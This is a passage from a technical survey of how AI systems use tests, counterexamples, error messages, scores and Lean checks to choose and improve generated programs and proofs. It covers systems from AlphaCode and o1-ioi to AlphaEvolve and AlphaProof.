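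Suppose the model writes three tests for Backspace. Two correctly expect YES, for abcd → ad and abc → a. The third wrongly expects YES for abc → ac. Programs A, B and C pass the two correct tests and score 3 × 2 = 6. D and E pass none and score 0. F passes one correct test and the wrong one, and scores 1 × 2 = 2. The wrong test has little effect because only F passes it. But if the model misread the problem when it wrote both the programs and the tests, programs that share the misreading could get the highest score. Samadi and colleagues list CodeT among methods that researchers had tried only on a smaller scale than hard contest problems require.

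AlphaCode 2 kept AlphaCode's pipeline but replaced the models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), it sampled up to a million programs per problem from several fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro. About 5% passed the example tests, compared with under 1% for AlphaCode. The system kept the ten largest groups, and a reward model chose which program to submit from each. The reward model can help because programs in the same group may still differ on inputs that the generated tests missed.

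AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, and Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 would beat 85% of contestants. It needed about a hundred samples per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million. The better generator probably accounts for most of the reduction in samples, since filtering a hundred samples leaves only about five programs to choose from. The AlphaCode 2 report doesn't measure the reward model's contribution separately.

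The same approach works outside contests when a problem comes with its own examples. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and used the example pairs as tests. ARC Prize's *openai o1 results* puts his score at 43%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives about 5% for GPT-4o, though the two figures may come from different puzzle sets.

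These examples are stricter than the four YES/NO cases in Backspace. To pass a 10 × 10 grid, a program must get all 100 cells right, which rarely happens by luck. But several rules can fit the same examples. If the largest shape is also the leftmost one in every example, "recolour the largest shape" and "recolour the leftmost shape" both pass, but only one can be right if the largest shape in the new grid isn't the leftmost.

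Later ARC-AGI systems combined the filter with revision. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a system that reached 53.6% by putting its best-performing programs into new prompts. *Learning program synthesis with self-improving language models* (2025) presents one that samples and refines thousands of programs per puzzle, then takes a majority vote.

### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's o1-ioi extended AlphaCode's approach. OpenAI built it for the 2024 IOI by training its reasoning model o1 further on programming problems. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks with separate scores. A competitor may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask.

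*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how o1-ioi drew 10,000 programs for each subtask and grouped them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs. The model also wrote validators, programs that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules, and the system kept an input only if at least 75% of them accepted it. The system ranked the groups using a learned score, with penalties for crashes and for failing the public tests. OpenAI tuned the weights in this ranking on problems from earlier years.

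The system started with the hardest subtasks. If it had solved an easier subtask whose inputs were all valid for a harder one, it used that solution as a further check. It ran the solution and each candidate for the harder subtask on the easier subtask's inputs, and discarded any candidate whose outputs differed from the solution's. This gave it a set of inputs with almost certainly correct outputs, which AlphaCode lacked.

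In the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, and submitting all 10,000 would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. The selection method therefore gained 57 of the 206 points that perfect selection could have added.

On Codeforces, the simplest stage, rejecting programs that failed the public tests, helped most. It raised the model's rating from 1807 without selection to 2092. The full procedure raised it to 2214.

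OpenAI's next model, o3, reached 2724 without a hand-built procedure of this kind. Within a single attempt, it could write a program, run it on the public tests and revise it. It often also wrote a brute-force program that tried every possibility, which was too slow to submit but much easier to get right. In one published example, o3 generated random strings of one to four letters, ran both programs on them, and checked that the answers matched.

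A brute-force program supplies expected outputs, which AlphaCode's generated inputs lack. It is also less likely to share a mistake with the fast program, because the two use different methods. Both programs can still be based on the same misreading of the problem, and comparing them on tiny inputs won't show whether the fast program is too slow on large ones.

On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 395.64 points with 50 submissions per problem, again above the gold threshold. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The company concluded that o3's own checks had replaced the hand-designed grouping and ranking. That seems plausible, but o3 also had far more training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checks. The test was also retrospective, although OpenAI says the contest took place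 after the model's training data ended.

### Contest systems in 2025 and 2026

Hand-built selection remained useful for models that anyone can download. GenCluster, built by Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to write 5,000 programs per subtask for the 2025 IOI. It grouped the programs by their outputs on 100 generated inputs, then ranked the groups in a tournament. In each match, the model compared one program from each of two groups and picked one as better. Each group was in ten matches, and the system submitted programs starting with the groups that had the most wins.

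| How the system chose its submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no groups | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random, no groups | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs won the most votes | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each group | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the program that had the longest reasoning representing each group | 446.75 |

The best score was high enough for a gold medal, but it came from a single run and was only about eight points above the threshold. Running the programs sorted them by behaviour but didn't show which behaviour was right, so a model judged that in a tournament. The tournament used 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the programs. An OpenAI system, whose methods the company did not publish, scored 533.29 in the same year, which would have placed it sixth among the human contestants.

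NVIDIA's next system, GenCorrect, repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines a varied set of programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that extra training raised a small model's score on the 2025 IOI from 130 to 291, and that GenCorrect raised it to 468, so searching added slightly more than training. A system built around a larger model then scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems while the contest was under way, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. NVIDIA reported that score itself. The winning student, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

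OpenAI also beat the human finalists at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an elite contest in Japan that the company sponsored. Its system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that none of the 12 human finalists solved two of them. OpenAI also won the other division, where contestants compete for the best score on an open-ended problem, after coming second the year before.

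In the algorithm division, two problems remained unsolved after two hours and several attempts, and OpenAI's system took about three hours to solve the first of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model with a small harness for using more computation on each problem. This suggests a simpler design than o1-ioi, but the description doesn't include how the harness chose what to submit.

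## Using error messages, counterexamples and scores to choose the next attempt

AlphaCode used the example tests only to discard programs, and its model never received the results. A system that feeds results back to its model can rule out many candidates after one failure, if the check returns enough detail.

When a check returns only pass or fail, a failure rules out just the attempt that failed. An error message from a compiler or a proof checker such as Lean also locates the fault, so the next attempt can keep the rest. A test can return a counterexample, which is an input the program gets wrong, together with the correct output. This rules out every program that gets that input wrong. Some checks return a numerical score, such as a running time, which lets the system rank its attempts and build on the best.

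### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Researchers in program synthesis turned counterexamples into a search method long before language models could write code. The method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, works as follows:

1. Propose a program that gives the right output on every counterexample collected so far. At the start there are none, so any program will do.
2. Have the verifier compare the program with the specification on all inputs.
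3. If the verifier finds no error, return the program. Otherwise, add the new counterexample to the list and go back to the first step.
4. If no program in the language fits the list, stop, because the language contains no solution.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured how much the counterexamples save on a family of very small programs. Each program combines a row of true-or-false inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value is left. Each combination is AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of the two values is true). With four inputs there are three operators to choose, which gives 27 programs.

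Suppose the target is (a AND b) OR (c AND d), and the verifier goes through the inputs from 0000 to 1111 and returns the first mismatch. One possible search goes like this:

| Call | Program tried | Counterexample | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a AND b) AND (c AND d) | 0011 should give 1 | 12 |
| 2 | (a OR b) OR (c OR d) | 0001 should give 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (a AND b) XOR (c AND d) | 1111 should give 1 | 4 |
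| 4 | (a OR b) OR (c AND d) | 0100 should give 0 | 1 |
| 5 | (a AND b) OR (c AND d) | none | accepted |

On the input 0011, a and b are both 0, so they combine to 0 under any operator. For the output to be 1, c and d must combine to 1, which requires AND or OR, and the top operator must be OR or XOR. That leaves 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 programs. If the first call had returned only "fail", 26 would have remained.

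With eight inputs, there are seven operators and 2,187 programs. Lu used each program in turn as the target, with sixteen different orders of candidates. A blind search, which tried the candidates in order, needed 1,094 verifier calls on average, as expected when the target is equally likely to be anywhere from first to 2,187th. A search that kept the counterexamples and skipped every candidate that contradicted one needed 10.42 calls on average and never more than 35.

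Both searches found every target, so the counterexamples shortened the search without changing which targets it could reach. But when the system was permitted to edit only the four operators that read the inputs directly, it could reach only 81 of the 2,187 targets, however long it searched.

The hundredfold reduction is in verifier calls, and computation fell by much less. The guided search still tries candidates in the same order as the blind search and stops at the same program. It tests each candidate against the stored counterexamples instead of calling the verifier, and Lu did not count those tests. The experiment also used no neural model, and its verifier had a complete table of the right answers, so every counterexample was true. A false counterexample would have permanently excluded every correct program. The wrong median in HumanEval's description would do the same if a system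 stored it as a counterexample.

Including a counterexample in the prompt may make a language model more likely to write a correct program, but the model can still repeat the mistake. The harness can run each new program on the stored counterexamples and reject it if it fails any of them, before running the full check.

Quick screening of this kind is worthwhile when the full check is slow, as it can be in Lean. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, needed about seven minutes to check 1,024 candidate proofs with 64 copies of Lean running at once. They trained models to predict Lean's verdict and error messages, and the combined predictor was right on 87.8% of candidates. They used it to choose which candidate Lean should check first. On problems from ProofNet, a set of formal statements, with at least one valid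 candidate, the first choice was valid 57.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a random choice. Lean still checks a proof before it is accepted, so a wrong prediction wastes time but cannot let an invalid proof through.

### Revising a failed attempt or drawing a fresh one

Repair uses more tokens per attempt than sampling because the model has to read the failed program and the error message, and in some systems it also writes an explanation before revising. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time and uses 1,000 tokens, while a repair uses 2,000. Repair is then the better next step only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. Studies that give both methods the same number of rounds therefore overstate the benefit of repair.

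Early methods such as Self-Debug, from 2023, had a model explain its own program, check the results of running it, and revise. That same year, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* compared repair with fresh sampling at equal budgets and found much less benefit than expected. On the APPS problems, repair helped GPT-3.5 slightly, and only when it started from many different programs. The results varied by model and problem set, partly because models that repair well also write better programs on the first attempt, which makes fresh sampling harder to beat.

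Newer models do better at repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) ran four models on HumanEval, and repair used between 11% and 54% fewer tokens than independent sampling. For three of the models, repair also solved at least as many problems. A 70-billion-parameter model solved 2.4 percentage points more with less than half the tokens, while an 8-billion-parameter model did better with fresh attempts. The differences in problems solved are small, since 2.4 points is four problems out of 164, and the benchmark is easy. The study also tested repair only with random sampling switched off, so the two methods differed in more than the feedback. Still, the pattern fits the earlier finding that repair depends on a model's ability to work out what went wrong.

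### Learned repair of Lean proofs

Lean's error messages are precise, but a general-purpose model may have seen few examples of how to act on them, because public proof collections leave out failed attempts. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) created such examples by breaking 39,492 correct proofs. They replaced a theorem with a related one or a tactic with a similar one, or had a language model rewrite one line or up to half of the proof. They kept the 260,125 versions that Lean rejected, each with its error message and the goals remaining where the error occurred.

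After training on these examples, a 4-billion-parameter model repaired 27.4% of 1,835 unseen broken proofs in one try, up from 1.1% before training. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialised prover eight times its size, repaired 26.8% under the same conditions.

The gains depended on how the errors were introduced. After training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover rose from 15.5% to 34.6% overall, and from 19.6% to 41.7% on proofs with an exchanged tactic. On proofs in which a language model had rewritten a single line, it fell from 20.0% to 18.5%, and on longer rewrites it rose only from 19.4% to 20.8%. The language model's errors are probably the most like those a prover makes on its own, so the overall figure may overstate how much the training helps in practice.

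Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, tested the 4-billion-parameter repair model more directly by putting it inside a prover. Their prover builds a tree of proof states. At each state, a small model proposes several tactics, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. An ordinary prover drops the rejected tactics, but this one sends each of them to the repair model with the proof state and Lean's error message, then tries the corrected version from the same state. They ran it on 1,990 theorems, for up to ten minutes each.

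Adding one repair per failed tactic raised the share of theorems proved at every setting. The last two columns below show the extra running time, summed over all the theorems, divided by the number of extra theorems proved, to compare adding a repair with proposing more tactics instead.

| Tactics per state | Proved without repair | Proved with one repair | Time per extra theorem, adding a repair | Time per extra theorem, adding tactics |
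|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 9.0% | 31 seconds | 3 minutes (from 1 to 3) |
| 3 | 20.9% | 23.8% | 17 minutes | 11 minutes (from 3 to 5) |
| 5 | 29.9% | 33.5% | 35 minutes | 29 minutes (from 5 to 8) |
| 8 | 34.8% | 38.7% | 72 minutes | not tested |

With a single tactic per state, proving more theorems takes far less time through repair than through proposing more tactics. With three or five, proposing more tactics takes somewhat less time. Deng and colleagues caution that theorems that reach the time limit inflate these averages, and they prefer to compare results with the same time limit for every theorem. When the prover proposes eight tactics, one repair adds 0.6 points after 100 seconds and 2.8 points after 600. But this comparison keeps the number of tactics fixed, so it doesn't show whether trying more tactics would have been a better use of the time.

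It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the error messages. The repair model is far larger than the model that proposes the tactics, and it might have found some of the missing steps from the proof state alone. Running the repair model without the error messages would separate their effect from that of the larger model.

Repair helped more when the prover was weaker. On competition-style problems from Lean Workbook, without the component that looks up relevant lemmas, allowing up to two repairs per tactic raised the share of proved theorems from 21.4% to 42.9% in one set of 98 and from 19.1% to 31.5% in another set of 89. A repaired proof took 45 seconds on average in the first set and 90 in the second. The times in the table are much longer for three or more tactics per state because they also include all the repairs that didn't lead to a proof.

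### When repair gets stuck

Most of those repairs failed. In the run with eight tactics per state, Lean rejected 89,634 tactics, and the repair model turned 6.2% of them into valid steps. It fixed 14.6% of the tactics that had made no progress, and 11.0% of those meant to close a goal by showing that its two sides are equal by definition. It fixed only 1.8% of type mismatches, where the tactic supplies one kind of object and the goal needs another. A type mismatch often means that the whole approach is wrong, which a small edit can't fix.

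Repairing the same tactic more than once added little. The first repair accounted for between 84% and 96% of the theorems gained with three. At eight tactics per state, the second and third repairs together gained three theorems and added almost two minutes to the average time. Because of the extra time, the prover also timed out on five or six theorems that it had solved without repair.

Repeated repairs can get stuck on a bad plan. A revision usually keeps the old program's plan, so if that plan rests on a misreading of the problem, each repair may fix a symptom and leave the misreading in place. A fresh attempt might avoid it. Some systems therefore start again after one or two repairs. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* describes a more flexible rule, called REx, for choosing between repairing and resampling. For each option, REx randomly draws a plausible success rate based on the results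 so far, then pursues the option with the highest draw. As a program's repairs keep failing, REx becomes less likely to choose it again.

### Search by score

A pass-or-fail check is of little use when every valid answer can be improved. A common test problem for score-based search is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator in *EvoAlloc* (2026) checks that the circles lie inside the square and don't overlap, then returns the sum of their radii. If two valid packings score 2.5 and 2.6, the system can start its next attempt from the one that scored 2.6.

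FunSearch, DeepMind's first well-known system of this kind, searched among programs that construct such objects instead of among the objects themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can be worthwhile even though calling a language model takes far more compute than moving a circle. Elegant mathematical objects often have short descriptions as code, while the many mediocre ones that trap an ordinary search often do not, so a search among short programs can skip most of the mediocre ones. FunSearch changed a single Python function of up to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from small models. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, the problem of finding how many points one can choose in a certain high-dimensional grid with no three in a line.

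Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a successor to FunSearch that changes whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The user writes a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows. The system puts programs from a database into a prompt with the instructions, and the language model proposes a change to the code, called a mutation. The system compiles and runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores it. If the program is correct and ranks near the top, the system adds it to the database, and later mutations can start from it.

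A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill up with variants of one idea. AlphaEvolve can divide programs into separately evolving populations, called islands. It can also group programs by features such as length and keep the best in each group. This gives a program with a mediocre score but an unusual method time to improve. It also addresses the problem of a chain of repairs that starts from a bad plan.

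For hard problems, the programs in AlphaEvolve's database are themselves search procedures, and each gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. One call to the language model can thus start a search that examines millions of candidates with little compute. *EvoAlloc* gives an example, a program for packing circles. The program starts from several layouts, including a hexagonal one and one that favours the corners. It shifts the centres at random for up to 35,000 steps, adjusts them further, and then calculates the largest radii that fit. It returns the best packing from any of the starting layouts.

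The system learns during such a run only by updating its database and prompts. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which keeps the model's weights fixed, with TTT-Discover, which trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve.

AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions for the kissing number problem, which asks for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. Anyone can check the arrangement by calculating distances. The system has also raised five lower bounds on Ramsey numbers by one each, according to Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*. For example, the bound on R(3,13) rose from 60 to 61. A network of 60 points proves the new bound if no three points are all connected to each other and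 no thirteen are all unconnected. Search by score suits such problems because a single example proves a lower bound, but it can't show that no better example exists.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. On one simple problem, many runs with the cheapest model beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the same model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. The system did best when small improvements in the program led to small improvements in the score, and it sometimes struggled otherwise.

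The score also has to reward what the user wants. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but the specialists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. The difference probably depends on how much of the problem was already stated exactly. For example, a mathematician who wants a large set with a stated property already has most of the evaluator.

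### How much the evolution adds

The database and the selection by score may not explain these results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared code evolution with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. AlphaEvolve is not public, so the paper used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. One simple method drew independent programs and kept the best. The other drew a batch of programs, picked some at random from those that had run without errors, regardless of score, put them into the next prompt, and repeated this for a few generations.

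Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in generations did so on six. On circle packing, independent sampling scored 2.632, sampling in generations 2.63590 and ShinkaEvolve 2.63598. AlphaEvolve had reported 2.63586. On the kissing number, the two simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so this gap doesn't show that its search method is better.

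The prompt and the problem formulation mattered more. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and suggests placing circles at the corners and using particular optimisation software. The system reached its previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one with a plain description of the problem. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower scores are better, every method stopped at 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

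Selection by score does help in some settings. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used a language model to write programs that manage a mobile network, and allowed each method 64 proposals per run. One evolutionary run used them for 16 initial programs and twelve rounds of four mutations. Repeated prompting without scores gained little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving. The model may rarely write the better programs from the description alone.

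In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) suggest why such comparisons disagree. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying the number of runs and the length of each run, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the budget. On one task, the worst method with one run was the best with forty. On another, stopping long runs earlier and starting new ones would have produced better scores. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve a single run per problem, so their ranking might change with a larger budget, although their point about restating the problem would still hold.

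Some later systems are much simpler. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, for a total of $28. Its system is a single Python script that keeps only the current best program, asks the model for one change at a time, and confirms each result with an independent verifier. More elaborate open systems have also continued to appear. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which evolves several populations of programs called islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

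### Quantum circuits as a test of scoring

In October 2026, Anthropic used scores to guide a search for better quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer carries out. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model wrote circuit designs as Python programs, received test results and a score, and tried again. The score was the number of qubits (units of quantum memory) multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation. In seven of eight tasks, the model's designs used fewer of both than earlier designs. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that the score fell by factors of 4.1 to more than 9,100.

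The search had the same weakness as a long chain of repairs. Claude tended to prefer well-known approaches and doubt apparent improvements, so the researchers made it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally prompted it to look more widely. The evaluator also tested each circuit on only a sample of inputs.

*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind search with a stricter check. Teams of agents wrote circuits along with Lean proofs that each circuit did its task within a stated resource limit, as Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026) explains. Lean therefore checked both the circuit's correctness and the resource limit used to score it. An idea had to pass Lean before it could enter a shared notebook, according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes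 de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026). Agents from different teams also met every four hours to compare proposals. The notebook worked like AlphaEvolve's database, but with a proof required for entry.

The cost of a circuit for studying nuclear fusion fell by a factor of 11.8, and its memory fell from 5,650 to 4,338 error-corrected qubits. Across all the tasks, the improvements ranged from a factor of 2.49 to a factor of 290. These are Google DeepMind's own figures, and no existing quantum computer can run the circuits. The formal statements and verified solutions are public, so other researchers can rerun the proofs and check whether the statements describe the right task.

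## AlphaProof's step-by-step search in Lean

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses Lean's check of each tactic to prune its search. In 2024 it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. The results below are for the 2024 system, which later provers have surpassed.

### How Lean checks an unfinished proof

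At each point in a proof, Lean keeps a list of goals and the facts available for proving each one. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a tactic either fails or replaces a goal with a list of new goals, which may be empty. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

Suppose the task is to prove "A and B and A" from the facts A and B. Two tactics are enough, as in a similar example in Lean's *Tactics*, a textbook chapter:

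```lean
theorem demo (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro ha
  exact And.intro hb ha
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The two facts are named `ha` and `hb`. `And.intro` builds a proof of "X and Y" from a proof of X and a proof of Y. The opening tactic supplies only the proof of X, so Lean returns Y as a new goal.

| After this tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | A ∧ B ∧ A |
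| `apply And.intro ha` | B ∧ A |
| `exact And.intro hb ha` | none |

If the model had opened with `apply And.intro hb`, Lean would have rejected it at once, because `hb` proves B but the left half of the goal is A. The search can then prune every proof that begins this way.

Rejecting tactics at each step shrinks the search more as the proof gets longer. If a model proposes six tactics at every step, there are about 60 million possible sequences of ten tactics. If Lean rejects three of the six each time, about 59,000 remain.

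A tactic that Lean accepts can still be a mistake. The textbook gives the example of proving 2 + 3 = 5 with a tactic that replaces 3 with an arbitrary number x. Lean accepts the tactic and returns the goal 2 + x = 5, which is unprovable. According to *The Tactic Language* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean's `first` command runs a list of tactics in order and takes the first one that succeeds. If the tactic that replaces 3 came first in the list, `first` would choose it and the proof would get stuck. A prover therefore needs to keep several approaches open and estimate which are worth pursuing.

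### The network's proposals and estimates

AlphaProof treats a proof as a single-player game. The position is the current list of goals and facts, printed as text, and a move is a tactic. A 3-billion-parameter neural network takes the position as input and proposes six tactics. It also estimates how many more tactics the proof needs, as a measure of difficulty.

Hubert and colleagues set the rewards so that shorter proofs score better. Each tactic gets a reward of −1, and the return from a position is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof. But if a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, only the longest branch counts. A split into two subgoals that need four tactics each has a return of −4, while a split into subgoals that need one and seven has a return of −7. Adding up the branches would give −8 in both cases. Counting only the longest branch encourages the system to divide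 a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The number of tactics is a rough measure of difficulty, because one tactic can do a great deal. A problem from the 2020 IMO asks for a proof that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

for real numbers $a \ge b \ge c \ge d > 0$ that add up to 1. AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues published, has just two tactics. One brings in a standard inequality between weighted averages, which implies that $a^a b^b c^c d^d$ is at most $a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$. The other calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for inequalities, with a few cubes of differences as hints. Choosing those hints is part of the work, but the procedure does the rest of the algebra.

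### How the tree search works

The search builds an AND–OR tree. Each ordinary node is a position, and each of its branches is a tactic. Only one of these tactics has to succeed, so the branches are joined by "or". When a tactic produces several independent subgoals, AlphaProof adds an "and" node and must prove every subgoal under it.

Each round of the search, called a simulation, has three steps:

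1. Starting from the original statement, follow the most promising branches until they reach a position that the search has not yet explored.
2. Ask the network for six tactics and run them in Lean. Discard those that fail, and merge those that lead to the same position.
3. Estimate the difficulty of the position, and use the estimate to update every branch on the path back to the start.

To find the most promising tactic $a$ at a position $s$, AlphaProof picks the highest value of

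$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

$Q$ is high when few steps seem to remain. With $T$ steps left it equals $0.99^{T-1}$, so five steps give 0.96 and twenty give 0.83. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics the search has rarely tried. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried tactic $a$ in position $s$. $c(s)$ sets the size of the bonus and grows slowly with the number of visits to the position.

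The factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network assigned to the tactic, but with the published setting of $\tau$ = 200 it hardly affects the choice. A tactic with 5,000 times the probability of another gets a bonus only about 4% larger. The network's probabilities therefore matter mostly through which tactics it proposes, and the search chooses among those largely by their estimated distance from a finished proof.

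At an "and" node, the search reverses the preference and favours the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. This makes sense because if any one subgoal cannot be proved, all work on the others is useless.

Six proposals may not include the right one. AlphaProof therefore uses progressive sampling, which asks the network for six more tactics once the search has visited a position often enough. The rule is to sample again when

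$$n(s) \le C\,N(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times the network has already made proposals there and $N(s)$ is the number of visits. With the published settings, $C$ = 0.01 and $\alpha$ = 0.6, the second batch comes after about 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,800. Only the busiest positions in a long search get more than six proposals.

AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt. It can return to an early alternative at any time because Lean can restore any earlier proof state. A chess program, by contrast, must commit to a move and then search again from the new position.

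Every simulation calls Lean, so Lean's speed limits the size of the search. Google DeepMind compiled some frequently used tactics, making them up to six times as fast, and set a time limit for each tactic. While the search works on one subgoal, it fills the others with a placeholder axiom. A finished proof must therefore pass a separate run of the standard Lean program and a check that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

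### Training on 80 million translated statements

Google DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Each example pairs a position in a proof with the tactic a person chose there. The network could then imitate human proofs, but learning by trial and error required far more formal statements than people had written.

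The team fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each problem, turning about a million problems into around 80 million formal statements. The translations were often wrong. The final version of the translator got 60% right on a test set of 50 IMO problems, with one try each.

A mistranslated statement is still useful for training, because Lean correctly checks proofs of whatever statement it is given. Suppose the original problem is to prove that $n^2 \ge n$ for every positive integer $n$, and the translator writes "real number" instead of "integer". The new statement is false, since 1/2 squared is 1/4. AlphaProof can disprove it by giving 1/2 as a counterexample, and Lean can check the disproof like any other proof. If the mistranslated statement is true, it is just a different exercise. The truth of each statement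 isn't known in advance, so the training system assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it with equal probability. A mistranslation matters much more when someone wants a proof of a particular theorem.

The training system works mostly on statements that AlphaProof has hardly tried, or that it solves on some attempts but not others. It drops statements once AlphaProof has disproved them and rarely returns to those it has proved twelve times in a row. The search budget for a statement starts at 250 simulations and grows after each failure, up to a maximum of 16,000. The network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs, which train it to propose the tactics that worked and to predict how many steps remained at each point.

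This training took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and the translation took about 100,000. As training went on, AlphaProof needed much less search to solve the same share of problems. The final version solved about 30% of historical IMO problems with 300 simulations each, a share that earlier versions could not reach with far more simulations. Lean's checks therefore helped both to train AlphaProof to propose better proof steps and to search among the steps it proposed.

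### Learning from variants of one problem

A tree search repeats less work than independent sampling because many attempts share the same opening steps. But its separate paths still do not share information, as Rute (2024) pointed out in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*. If AlphaProof finds a useful trick on one branch, the network is no more likely to propose it on another, because its weights stay fixed during the search.

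For the hardest problems, AlphaProof therefore continues to train while it is solving the problem, a method that Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. Gemini writes variants of the target statement, guided by a collection of 791 examples. A variant may be a special case, a generalisation, a possible lemma or an analogous problem. A program adds others by systematically changing the assumptions and the goal.
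2. The system keeps the variants that are valid Lean statements and uses promising ones to generate more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.
3. A copy of the trained network tries to prove or disprove the variants and the target itself, and learns from each success.
4. When it proves the target, the system stops.

As invented examples, one variant of the 2020 IMO inequality might set $c$ equal to $d$, and another might require only the bound on $a^a b^b c^c d^d$. The system can try variants without first determining which are true or useful. Lean verifies the proofs that AlphaProof finds, and the network is trained on them. It can then propose steps for the target that it would almost never have proposed before.

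Unlike a system that uses repair, AlphaProof learns nothing from a failed proof of the target, only from successes on nearby problems.

### What more search and more training added

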